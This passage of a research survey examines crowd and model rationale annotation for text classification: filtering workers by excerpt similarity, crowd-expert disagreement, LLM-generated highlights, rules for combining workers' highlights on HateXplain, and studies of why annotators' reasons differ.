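Their more successful method measures the similarity of every pair of excerpts for a page as the share of characters that match. It rounds the highest similarity down to the nearest tenth to set a threshold, so a highest score of 0.87 gives a threshold of 0.8. It then discards any rating whose excerpt does not reach the threshold with at least one other excerpt, and takes a majority vote of the remaining ratings. This raised accuracy from 92% to 96%, and from 84% to 91% on a finer scale that separated relevant from highly relevant pages.

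Statistical methods that weight workers by their estimated reliability didn't produce this gain. Kutlu and colleagues suggest this is because those methods use a worker's record over the whole dataset, whereas an odd excerpt can reveal a single mistake by a worker who is usually reliable.

The gain did not appear in a larger test. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected 24,955 ratings with excerpts for 4,991 pages from a later TREC evaluation. Filtering by similarity lowered agreement with the experts from 79.9% to 77.9% of pages under majority voting, and from 79.8% to 74.9% under weighted voting. The two studies differed in their topics, choice of pages and the order in which workers saw them, so the cause of the different results is unclear.

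One possible cause is a weakness in the rule. Workers had to type a fixed sentence when the text of a page did not help them decide. If two workers typed it, their "excerpts" were identical, the threshold became 1.0, and the program discarded every worker who had quoted a different passage. Two careless workers could therefore get three careful ones discarded. The larger study had careless workers, since 11.5% of the ratings came with text that was not on the page. Searching the page for the submitted text detects these ratings, regardless of what other workers chose.

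### When the crowd and the expert disagree

Comparisons with experts usually count every mismatch as the crowd's error. McDonnell and colleagues had reason to doubt this after a pilot study with TREC ratings. One of the researchers rated each page without seeing the other answers. The researcher and the crowd agreed, but neither matched the official ratings. The experts had left no rationales, so the researchers never found out why, and they switched to another set of pages for the main study.

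In 2018, Kutlu and colleagues chose 200 pages on which the crowd's majority differed from the NIST expert. Two of the researchers rated each page independently, before seeing anyone else's answer, and then recorded whether they agreed or disagreed with the expert, and whether strongly or slightly. They chose "strongly" when they saw clear evidence in the page and "slightly" when the other answer was also reasonable, for example if someone read the search topic differently.

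They sided with the expert in 51.5% of cases. In the other 48.5%, they attributed the expert's rating to human error (21.5% of all expert ratings), miscellaneous reasons (7%), or subjective differences (20%), such as how much useful material a page needs before it counts as relevant. They attributed 37% of the 1,000 individual crowd ratings of the same pages to human error and 6% to subjective differences. The workers therefore made more errors than the experts, but many of the mismatches were not crowd errors.

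Both kinds of mismatch appear in individual topics. On a topic that asked for folk remedies for a sore throat, the researchers sided with the crowd on eight of the nine pages they inspected. The expert apparently did not count home or herbal remedies. On a topic that asked for a list of the major battles of the American Revolution, the researchers sided with the expert on seven of eight pages. Many workers had accepted pages about the Revolution that mentioned no battles.

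The rate at which the researchers rejected the expert's rating is 47% when projected to all the disagreements in the dataset. If those cases count in the crowd's favour, its accuracy rises from 80% to about 89%. This estimate is rough because it includes cases where either answer was reasonable and leaves out pages where the crowd and the expert made the same mistake.

The workers' excerpts also revealed errors that a comparison of labels would have missed. About 27% of the crowd ratings that matched the researchers' own seemed to be right by accident, because the worker had misunderstood the topic, missed the relevant passage or copied text from another page.

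This procedure has its own bias. The researchers could read the crowd's evidence but not the expert's, so they may have found the crowd's reasons easier to accept. Kutlu and colleagues recommend that experts supply rationales too.

A mismatch can also be judged against how often experts disagree among themselves. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* reports a study of labels, not highlights, for lung ultrasound clips. The experts were unanimous on only 52.5% of the 198 test clips, and the crowd on 35.4%. Clips that divided the crowd also tended to divide the experts (a correlation of 0.70). Where at least 80% of the crowd's opinions agreed, the crowd's answer matched the experts' consensus on 96% of the clips. Disagreement within a crowd can therefore indicate that an item is hard even for specialists.

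For highlights, a study could combine both approaches. At least two specialists would mark each text separately, using the same instructions as the workers, because the wording of instructions affects how much people mark. If the specialists have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, and the workers' combined marks have a kappa of 0.6 with each specialist, the crowd agrees with each specialist as well as the specialists agree with each other. Someone who doesn't know who marked what could then decide, for each disputed word, whether one side is wrong or both choices are reasonable.

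### Highlights made by language models

A language model can mark evidence far more cheaply than crowd workers or experts can. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle asked four fairly small models (versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters) to classify texts and then pick out the words that supported their answers. They compared these words with human highlights only where the model's answer was correct.

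On English film-review excerpts, the models' kappa with people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, both for highlights from Prolific workers and for a separate set from two native speakers with linguistic training. Agreement was lower on news articles about forced labour. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for signs of excessive overtime, which articles tend to describe with obvious words such as "hours", and from 0.12 to 0.17 for the abuse of a worker's vulnerability.

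The models' lowest scores overall came from a task about climate claims, in which annotators marked the words in Wikipedia excerpts that supported or contradicted a claim. The best model had a kappa of 0.24 with the combined human marks, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.18. The three annotators, whom the researchers had recruited personally, averaged only 0.36 with each other, so the models' low scores partly reflect disagreement among the annotators.

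The disagreements between human and model highlights in the forced-labour articles were partly systematic. Brandl and Eberle examined the words with the most effect on each model's answer. Those from human highlights were more often about the victims' stories, such as "vulnerable" and "She told me", while those from the models' highlights more often concerned numbers, places and procedures. A developer who replaced the human highlights with the models' would therefore get a different specification, not just a noisier version of the same one.

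When the researchers masked words from a model's own highlight, starting with the most influential, the model's confidence in the correct answer fell at least as fast as when they masked words from a human highlight. This is good evidence that the models' highlights are faithful, meaning that they show which words the models rely on. But faithfulness does not make a highlight a good training target. If a model relies on the exclamation mark in a film review, training on its faithful highlight would reinforce a cue that human rationales are supposed to exclude.

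Using a separate model as the annotator partly avoids this problem, because it may not have the trained model's biases. *Learning to Explain* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to highlight 5,971 film-review excerpts and 2,426 ungrammatical sentences for training. George Mihaila, who ran the study, compared several models and prompts with human highlights before choosing one, and kept only the items that the model also labeled correctly. Against a small set of human highlights for film reviews, the chosen prompt had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77, so people had not marked about four in ten of the words that Claude highlighted. For grammar, where an error is usually in one place, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.92.

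Mihaila then trained a small network to predict these machine-made highlights from BERT's attention weights, and tested it on human highlights in hate speech, a task it had not seen. Its token F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the best of thirteen existing attribution methods and 0.29 for random marking. So the network learned something about human marking in general from the machine-made highlights. Mihaila left BERT unchanged, so the training did not affect what BERT relied on.

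### Checking a highlight instead of making one

Two people checked Claude's highlights in part of the test data. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.84 on film reviews but only 0.64 on 51 ungrammatical sentences. *Learning to Explain* compares these figures with 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset in which three people marked each item, and concludes that the annotations are reliable. The main text says that the two people annotated the test sets independently, but the appendix says that they verified the model's highlights. Verifying highlights can produce much higher agreement than annotating independently, even if nobody's opinion changes.

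Two people might each mark 20 words in a 100-word review, with 10 of those words in common. They would disagree on 20 words, giving a kappa of about 0.38. If both instead edited the same draft highlight, the draft would match one of them on each disputed word, and only the other would have a reason to change it. If each person made half the changes they wanted, about 10 of those disagreements would disappear. The draft might also contain four mistakes that both wanted to fix, and on about two of these only one of them would make the change. They would then disagree on about 12 words, giving a kappa of about 0.63.

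Some of the extra agreement could reflect a real improvement. People who search a text from scratch overlook things, and in *Crowd vs. Expert* missed content was one of the two main causes of crowd error. A draft can draw their attention to a word they would have accepted but did not notice. It also shows how much to mark, which removes the difference between people who mark single words and those who mark whole phrases. But a draft that leaves out a relevant word doesn't help reviewers find it, and two reviewers who both miss the word will still agree with each other about it.

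The search-relevance reviewers corrected most of the wrong ratings, which shows that people don't always accept an answer they are shown. But they were checking one rating against a whole page, and they had to explain their decision. Someone checking a highlight must decide separately about every word, and leaving the draft unchanged takes no effort.

A study could measure how much reviewers rely on the draft by deleting some relevant words from it, adding some irrelevant ones, and counting how many of these changes the reviewers undo. It could also ask a second pair of people to mark the same texts from scratch and compare the results. Mihaila does not report either test or say how many of Claude's marks the two people changed.

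## Combining several workers' rationales into one training target

Workers often mark different words in the same text, but most training methods accept only one mask per text, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the marks. That choice is part of the specification, because the rule can drop a word that one worker considered essential or keep a word that only one worker marked.

### Five rules applied to one phrase

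Suppose a negative review contains the phrase "not worth the money". Worker A marks "not worth", worker B marks "worth" and "money", and worker C marks only "worth".

| | not | worth | the | money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worker C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intersection (everyone marked it) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority (at least two marked it) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
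| Union (anyone marked it) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Intersection and majority vote both keep only "worth", dropping the "not" that Worker A marked. A method that penalises reliance on unmarked words would then train the model to ignore "not", and without "not" the phrase is praise. This error arises even though no worker was careless.

Taking the union restores "not", but it also gives "money" the same status as "worth", although only one person marked "money". Averaging produces a soft rationale that keeps this difference. If a method uses the averages as shares of the model's attention, "worth" should get 60% and "not" and "money" 20% each. But any rule that only counts marks will treat "not" and "money" the same, even though only "not" reverses the meaning of the phrase.

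Changing one worker's marks can change the results. If worker C had marked only "not", the majority mask would be "not worth" and the intersection would be empty.

On longer texts, a rule that excludes more stray marks also misses more of the evidence. For example, three workers might annotate a 20-word post with five relevant words, each marking a relevant word 60% of the time and an irrelevant one 10% of the time, with independent mistakes. On average, the intersection contains about one relevant word and almost no irrelevant ones. The majority mask contains about three relevant words and 0.4 irrelevant ones, and the union contains nearly all five relevant words and about four irrelevant ones. With ten workers, the union would contain about ten irrelevant words, so a rule that works for three workers may be useless for ten.

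In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li (2026) add a sampling rule that picks the intersection, majority or union mask at random for each post on each pass through the training data. In the example, two of the three masks contain only "worth", so "not" would be in the target about a third of the time.

With three workers, sampling and averaging give the same target in the long run. A word that one worker marked appears only in the union, so it is labeled 1 in a third of the draws. A word that two workers marked appears in both the union and the majority mask, so it is labeled 1 in two thirds of the draws. Both targets contain the same information about the workers, so if the two rules produce very different models, the cause is probably how the training program uses the targets.

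### MARTA: estimating each worker's reliability

All five rules treat every worker as equally reliable. *MARTA* (Arous, Dolamic and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates each worker's reliability while training the classifier. It handles yes-or-no labels and highlights made of whole sentences rather than words. It has two kinds of data from workers and three unknowns.

| Symbol | Meaning | Status |
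|---|---|---|
| $A_{i,j}$ | the label worker $j$ gave document $i$ | known |
| $B_{s,j}$ | 1 if worker $j$ marked sentence $s$, otherwise 0 | known |
| $z_i$ | the true label of document $i$ | estimated, unless an expert supplied it |
| $\alpha_s$ | 1 if sentence $s$ really supports the label, otherwise 0 | estimated |
| $r_j$ | the reliability of worker $j$, from 0 to 1 | estimated |

The classifier predicts a label $P_s$ for each sentence and gives the sentence an attention weight $a_s$. The weights in a document add up to 1. Its prediction for the document is the weighted sum of the sentence predictions:

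$$\theta_i = \sum_{s} a_s P_s$$

The same attention weight is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is a genuine rationale. Arous and colleagues assume that worker $j$ gives the correct label with probability $r_j$ and judges each sentence correctly with the same probability.

Training repeats four steps until the estimates settle:

1. Revise the estimate of each document's label by combining the classifier's prediction with the workers' labels, giving more weight to reliable workers.
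2. Revise the estimate of each sentence's importance in the same way, from the attention weight and the workers' marks.
3. Revise each worker's reliability according to how well the worker's labels and marks fit the new estimates.
4. Retrain the classifier so that its predictions move towards the revised labels and its attention towards the revised sentence estimates.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with unknown quantities. If the reliabilities were fixed numbers, the odds that a sentence is a genuine rationale in step 2 would be

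$$\frac{a_s}{1-a_s} \times \prod_{j \text{ marked } s} \frac{r_j}{1-r_j} \times \prod_{j \text{ did not mark } s} \frac{1-r_j}{r_j}$$

Suppose a review has two sentences and the classifier gives each an attention weight of 0.5. A worker with a reliability of 0.9 marks the first sentence, and two workers with a reliability of 0.6 don't. The odds that the first sentence is a genuine rationale are 1 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance, although a majority vote would have dropped it.

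In step 3, MARTA credits the worker who marked the sentence with 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a wrong one, and each of the other two with 0.2 of a correct answer and 0.8 of a wrong one. It stores these running totals as a probability distribution rather than a single number. Nine correct answers out of ten and 90 out of 100 both suggest a reliability of about 0.9, but the second record justifies more confidence.

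A single reliability score is a strong assumption. A worker who labels every review correctly but marks only one of three relevant sentences will look partly unreliable. The score also counts a missed sentence and a wrongly marked one as equally bad, although workers who mark few sentences mostly err by missing relevant ones.

Arous and colleagues tested MARTA on two datasets. For Wiki-Tech, 58 workers on Mechanical Turk made 4,488 judgements about whether 1,413 Wikipedia articles described technologies that companies commonly use, and copied a supporting snippet for each. The Amazon dataset, from an earlier study, has 6,744 judgements by 449 workers on whether 400 reviews were about books. That is about three judgements per article and 17 per review. The researchers trained on half the documents, also using the correct labels for that half, and averaged the results over ten runs.

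On Wiki-Tech, MARTA found the relevant articles with an F1 of 0.680, compared with 0.618 for ALBERT, a small language model trained without rationales. Accuracy hardly changed (0.886 against 0.882). On the Amazon reviews, F1 rose from 0.946 to 0.960. Arous and colleagues report an overall F1 improvement of 5.76%, which is the average of the relative gains over ALBERT on the two datasets.

These results don't show how much the reliability estimates contributed. Arous and colleagues also trained MARTA's attention-based classifier alone, and the full system's accuracy was 23% higher on Wiki-Tech. But the classifier alone used no human rationales, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the rationales and the weighting of workers. Another baseline, RA-CNN, learned from sentences that most workers had marked, and its F1 was only 0.432 on Wiki-Tech. RA-CNN is a different and older kind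 of network, so its score isn't evidence against majority voting. They didn't train MARTA's own classifier on majority-vote highlights, which would have tested the weighting separately.

The weighting also seems to need a fair number of correct labels. On Wiki-Tech, MARTA beat its attention-based classifier only when at least 30% of the documents had correct labels for training. Arous and colleagues suggest that with fewer labels, MARTA can't identify the reliable workers well enough to justify estimating the extra quantities.

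On Wiki-Tech, MARTA found 71.1% of the sentences that workers had marked, but workers had marked only 21.7% of the sentences it selected. Arous and colleagues attribute the low precision to workers' tendency to mark one sentence while MARTA picks several relevant ones. Their examples fit this explanation, but the scores would be the same if many of the extra sentences were irrelevant.

### How workers marked HateXplain

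Most experiments that compare aggregation rules use HateXplain, because it is one of the few large datasets with separate highlights from several workers. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab that contained words from lists used in earlier hate-speech research. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rate of 95% and 5,000 accepted tasks. In a pilot that did not test highlighting, 621 workers labelled 20 posts each, and the researchers kept 253 who classified them accurately.

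Three workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority label became final. The researchers left out of their analysis 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed. They then sent the posts labelled hateful or offensive back to workers to highlight the words that justified the final label. They tried to reach the workers who had labelled each post but couldn't always do so, so some highlights come from people who had not labelled the post.

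Each of these posts has highlights from two or three workers. When there are only two and they disagree about a word, there is no majority. With two workers, a rule that keeps words marked by at least half of them produces the union of their highlights, and a rule that requires more than half produces the intersection. Two researchers who both report using majority vote may therefore have trained on different masks.

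Workers marked about 5.5 of the roughly 23 words in a typical post. The three content words they marked most often in hate speech appear in 30% of all hateful posts. Much of the evidence therefore consists of a few words that most people would mark.

Later papers give different figures for how well HateXplain's workers agreed. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46, which must refer to labels because they give it where they describe the labelling and compare it with other hate-speech datasets that have no highlights. They report no separate figure for highlights. Muscato and colleagues give 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. *Learning to Explain* therefore used the wrong figure when it compared its own agreement on highlights with 0.46, although 0.49 would have led to the same conclusion.

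To make a training target, Mathew and colleagues averaged the workers' masks and applied a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For "not worth the money", a plain softmax gives shares of 0.21, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.21, so "the" gets 15% of the attention though no worker marked it. In a longer post, the unmarked words together get a larger share. If all the workers mark the same five words out of 23, the other 18 get 57% of the attention.

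Mathew and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a temperature, a setting that sharpens the shares, and tuning it on validation data. At a temperature of 0.2, "worth" gets 93% and "not" only 3%. Depending on the temperature, the same averages can therefore produce a target that is nearly flat or almost identical to the intersection. For normal posts, which have no highlights, the target gives every word an equal share.

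### Comparing the rules on HateXplain

Tsukamoto and Li trained BERT once with each rule, using the same labels and data split. They measured how well the model's attention scores matched the human marks by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is high when the words people marked have the highest attention scores, and it reaches 1 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

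| Rule | Accuracy | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.664 | 0.494 | 0.096 |
| Intersection | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.820 | 0.554 | 0.051 |
| Majority | 0.684 | 0.562 | 0.859 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| Union | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.873 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
| Sampling | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.872 | 0.526 | 0.040 |

Averaging the workers' rationales gave the best accuracy but the poorest match with human marks. Among intersection, majority and union, rules that kept more words had slightly lower accuracy and a higher AUPRC. Tsukamoto and Li suggest that union makes classification harder because it includes noisy words.

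Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret from single runs. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, also trained BERT on HateXplain. They used a different method and five random seeds, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.007. If Tsukamoto and Li's runs vary as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.01. Only the gap between averaging and union, 0.021 or about 40 test posts, is roughly twice that.

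Averaging's AUPRC is far too low for that kind of noise to explain, but the averaging rule itself doesn't easily explain it either. Sampling gives the same target in the long run, yet its AUPRC was 0.872. Tsukamoto and Li think averaged values guide the model less clearly, and a flat softmax would have that effect.

Scores for averaging varied widely across studies. Mathew and colleagues also found a low AUPRC when they trained BERT on averaged highlights, 0.626 compared with 0.778 without highlights. But the same kind of target raised the AUPRC of an older recurrent network from 0.643 to 0.841. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, used averaging with BERT and the same attention penalty weight as the other two teams, and got 0.868. The three BERT results for averaging differ far more than Tsukamoto and Li's results for intersection,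 majority and union, which suggests that implementation details mattered more than the choice among those three rules.

This affects the conclusions that Mehra and colleagues drew about union and intersection. They report that both match human marks much better than averaging does, with AUPRCs of 0.858 for union and 0.819 for intersection, against 0.626 for averaging. But 0.626 is the same score as in the dataset paper, and their own averaging run scored 0.868, higher than either rule. For accuracy they compared their own runs, and intersection came first (0.700), followed by averaging (0.689) and union (0.680).

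### Softer targets in English and Portuguese

Muscato and colleagues compared more kinds of target, training BERT models with two methods on HateXplain and HateBRXplain. HateBRXplain is a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts had annotated. The experts agreed with each other more than HateXplain's workers did, with an alpha of 0.62 for highlights.

The first, from Eilertsen and colleagues, is supervised rational attention (SRA). It adds a penalty when one of BERT's many sets of attention weights departs from the human mask. The second is masked rationale prediction (MRP), which Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) introduced in *Why Is It Hate Speech?* The model first learns to predict hidden parts of the human highlights from the surrounding words and the visible parts. It then learns to classify posts, without further penalty for departing from the highlights.

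Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better on evaluation measures. They count union and randomly chosen words as softer targets, along with averages. Their results for SRA are more mixed.

| Target for SRA | English: accuracy | English: token F1 | English: AUPRC | Portuguese: accuracy | Portuguese: token F1 | Portuguese: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
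| Union | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, with soft cross-entropy loss | 0.687 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Soft, with KL loss | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

In English, the soft target matched human marks best with a KL loss, which measures how far one distribution is from another, while majority vote gave the best accuracy. In Portuguese, majority vote matched human marks best on both measures, and the soft target with the KL loss had slightly higher accuracy. The choice of loss mattered more here than the choice between majority and soft targets. The two soft-target results come from the same highlights, but their token F1 differs by 0.21 in English and 0.33 in Portuguese.

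MRP results vary even more. In English, replacing majority with union raised one measure of plausibility, IoU, from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered the other, AUPRC, from 0.745 to 0.239. In Portuguese, two soft versions with different losses had accuracies of 0.714 and 0.918.

The clearest support for the conclusion concerns labels, where soft targets brought the model's predicted probabilities closer to the workers' votes. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, SRA's distance from the votes fell from 0.180 to about 0.12 in English and from 0.061 to about 0.05 in Portuguese. But these models had trained on the vote shares as well as on soft highlights, so we can't tell from the experiment what the soft highlights contributed. Union, which kept the majority labels, also reduced the distance to 0.124 in English.

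In English, SRA trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IoU score of any target, 0.557 against 0.539 for majority vote. These IoU scores are therefore weak evidence that one way of combining workers' rationales is better than another.

Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. The comparison with majority vote may also mix two sets of experiments. The majority-vote scores for SRA match, to three decimals, the five-seed averages that Eilertsen and colleagues had published, on every measure of explanation quality that both papers report. A new run with a single seed would be very unlikely to reproduce those averages exactly.

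The Portuguese results give another reason for doubt. Eilertsen and colleagues count a word as marked if at least half the annotators marked it. With two annotators, this gives the same mask as taking the union. If both papers applied that rule to the Portuguese highlights, the majority and union rows describe models trained on the same target, and something else must explain the gap in token F1 between 0.745 and 0.556.

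Muscato and colleagues used significance tests to compare hard and soft versions of their measures, such as ordinary accuracy and a version that uses the workers' votes, across about ten configurations. These tests don't address whether one training target produces a better model than another. For English, none of the differences between hard and soft measures was significant.

### Why studies disagree about union

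Mehra and colleagues, Tsukamoto and Li, and Muscato and colleagues provide seven comparisons between union and a stricter rule. Union had lower accuracy in all seven, by 0.001 to 0.022, although many of these gaps are within noise. Its AUPRC was higher in four and lower in three. By contrast, Kamp and colleagues mostly found union better than intersection on HateXplain, both for classification and for learning which words people had marked.

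The effect of adding a word to the target can depend on the training method. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention to one word takes attention from others. When SRA is trained on "not worth the money", the penalty under the majority mask is lowest when all of the attention is on "worth", while under the union mask it is lowest when "not", "worth" and "money" get a third each. A method that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word avoids this trade-off, because marking "not" doesn't lower the target for "worth". MRP trains the model on the masks before training it to classify, and the second stage can undo some of the masks' effect.

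The measure also matters, because a model tends to score well when the test uses the same rule as its training target. Training on the union doesn't teach a model to rank "worth" above "money". This doesn't hurt its score if the test counts every marked word as correct, but if the test counts only "worth" and the model ranks it third, precision is one in three. Training on the majority mask doesn't teach a model to rank "not" above "the", which can lower its score when the test counts every marked word.

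IoU also depends on how many words are chosen as the model's rationale. Mathew and colleagues always took the model's five highest-scoring words, so if the human highlight has two words, the IoU can't be higher than 2/5, which is below the 0.5 needed for a match. A fixed number of words therefore penalizes short highlights however well the model has learned them, and IoU scores from studies that choose words differently aren't comparable.

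None of these experiments tests whether a model relies on a spurious cue such as exclamation marks. The test posts came from the same sources as the training posts, so a model that relied on such a cue could still be accurate. Hate speech with obvious slurs is also an easy case for strict rules, because most workers mark the slur and the intersection keeps it, but in "not worth the money" the strict rules drop a word that changes the label. A fairer test of union would include many texts like this and evaluate the models on data where the spurious cue no longer correlates with the label.

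Some researchers avoid aggregation. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a model that predicts each annotator's own labels and written explanation for a pair of sentences, since two people can choose the same label for different reasons. A similar model for highlights could learn that annotator A tends to mark negations and annotator C marks single words. It would need enough examples from each person. A company that wants a single verdict on each review would still have to decide whose reasons the classifier should follow.

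## Studies of how and why annotators' reasons differ

Whether to settle a disagreement by majority vote or preserve it depends on its cause. A vote corrects the error if one worker in three marked the wrong word by accident, but if that worker had a good reason that the other two overlooked, training on the majority's answer teaches the model to ignore good evidence.

### Four sources of disagreement

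Two workers who read the review "A slow start, but a moving story and superb acting!" might mark different words for any of these reasons:

| Source | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One worker marks only "A" | The worker rejects the highlight on seeing it again later |
| Different readings of the instructions | One marks "superb", the other "a moving story and superb acting" | The highlights converge once both workers get the same clear rule |
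| Different but compatible reasons for the same label | One marks "moving story", the other "superb acting" | Each accepts the other's reason as a good one |
| Different judgments of the label | One calls the review positive, the other calls it mixed because of the "slow start" | Both keep their own label after reading the other's reason |

Marks alone rarely show why annotators' reasons differ. A worker who marks only "superb" may have been in a hurry, thought the task called for the fewest words, or not cared about the story. Researchers learn more if they also collect written reasons and then follow up with the annotators.

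In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied annotators' reasons in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who wrote them.

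The annotators approved 88.6% of their own reasons. Some of the rest were plain mistakes. In one item, the premise was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the hypothesis true with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four annotators later rejected. But another labelled it false because the text gives the price in cents, then rejected that reason even though two colleagues accepted it. Since the annotators could read everyone's reasons in the second round, some may have changed their minds rather than caught a mistake.

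Agreement on labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the labels that the annotators who chose them still endorsed, so mistakes probably caused part of the disagreement. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the labels that most of the other annotators approved. This increase is weaker evidence of mistakes, because removing labels that others reject would raise agreement even if every label were sensible. The annotators were mostly master's students in computational linguistics, and crowd workers may make mistakes more often.

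Written reasons can also expose misreadings directly. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected 1,415 explanations from 48 screened native speakers of English and found only six that showed the writer had misread the sentences. Control questions did not help filter out careless answers, because on 12 items that earlier annotators had labelled unanimously, the new workers often chose other labels and gave sensible reasons. In one item, the premise was that a museum displays some wax models, and the hypothesis was that thousands of people come to see them. The earlier annotators had all answered "neither", but one new worker argued that museums usually draw crowds.

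Confidence ratings suggest the same thing. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports five annotators' ratings of their confidence in each label, from 1 to 6. The average was 5.4 when all five agreed and still about 4.7 when they split three to two. People who were guessing would probably have reported less confidence, although someone who misreads a sentence can be just as sure.

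Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express these distinctions as a statistical model. The label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on several quantities:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation, $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's departure from it, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ represents the annotator's lasting habits, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse.

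They fitted simpler versions of this model to the data from *VariErr NLI*. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). When they counted only reasons that the annotators who wrote them later rejected, error rates varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). So people mostly depart from the consensus on hard items, but how often they take back their own reasons depends on the person. The figures for annotators are rough because there were only four.

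Instructions can also be read in more than one way. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers mark words in 100 short biographies of medical staff. Some workers marked the words that explain why the text describes, say, a surgeon, and others marked those that explain why it describes a surgeon rather than a physician. Workers marked eight words on average for the first question and four for the second. For one surgeon, they marked "medical degree" only when the question named no alternative. Workers with different questions agreed about as well as workers with the same question, so the main keywords stayed the same. A worker who gets the plain question may read "rather than a physician" into it and mark half as much as a colleague who doesn't. Only the workers with the longer question went through a selection round, which may explain part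 of the difference.

Eberle and colleagues also warn that a highlight shows how someone justifies a decision afterwards, not how the person reached it. When they compared highlights of film reviews with eye-tracking records from other readers, the two agreed with a kappa of only 0.31.

### The same label for different reasons

Annotators who agree on a label can still disagree about why it is right. Jiang and colleagues call this within-label variation. In one of their examples, a speaker complains about winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two workers called the hypothesis false, one because the speaker is talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. A model trained on the label alone could learn either inference or neither.

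They found 16 such cases among 122 items, or about 13%. Two explanations counted as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. They had chosen 110 of the items because earlier annotators had disagreed about the label, so the figure may not hold for ordinary data.

They also sorted the reasons why labels differed. In 28 items, the only cause was that some people added what was probably true and others stuck to the text. In 21, people disagreed only about the meaning of a word, such as whether "most pundits" implies a large number. In 15, they disagreed only about the main point of the hypothesis. This last kind of disagreement appeared in 28 items when those with several causes are included, and an earlier classification by linguists had no category for it.

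In *LiTEx*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted annotators' reasons into eight categories. They used e-SNLI, in which three workers had each explained a label they were given. The shares in the table come from a sample of 201 explanations that two people classified.

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential knowledge | Customs and typical causes | A girl in a blue dress need not be a flower girl | 32% |
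| Logical conflict | Statements that cannot both hold, or other logical limits | Three men are not two men | 24% |
| Syntactic | The same content in a different sentence structure | "Walking downtown" rephrases a longer description | 14% |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts | Not all houses have swimming pools | 11% |
| Pragmatic | What a sentence implies | A girl who takes off her shoes is barefoot | 8% |
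| Absence of mention | Missing information | The premise does not mention a lake | 6% |
| Semantic | Related word meanings | A plaid hat is a hat | 4% |
| Coreference | Two phrases for the same thing | The man in the shirt is the man in the T-shirt | 0% |

In the main study, 61.2% of 1,002 items had explanations from more than one category. People gave the most varied reasons when the hypothesis was true. Only 22% of those items had explanations from a single category, compared with 43% of the false items and 52% of the "neither" items.

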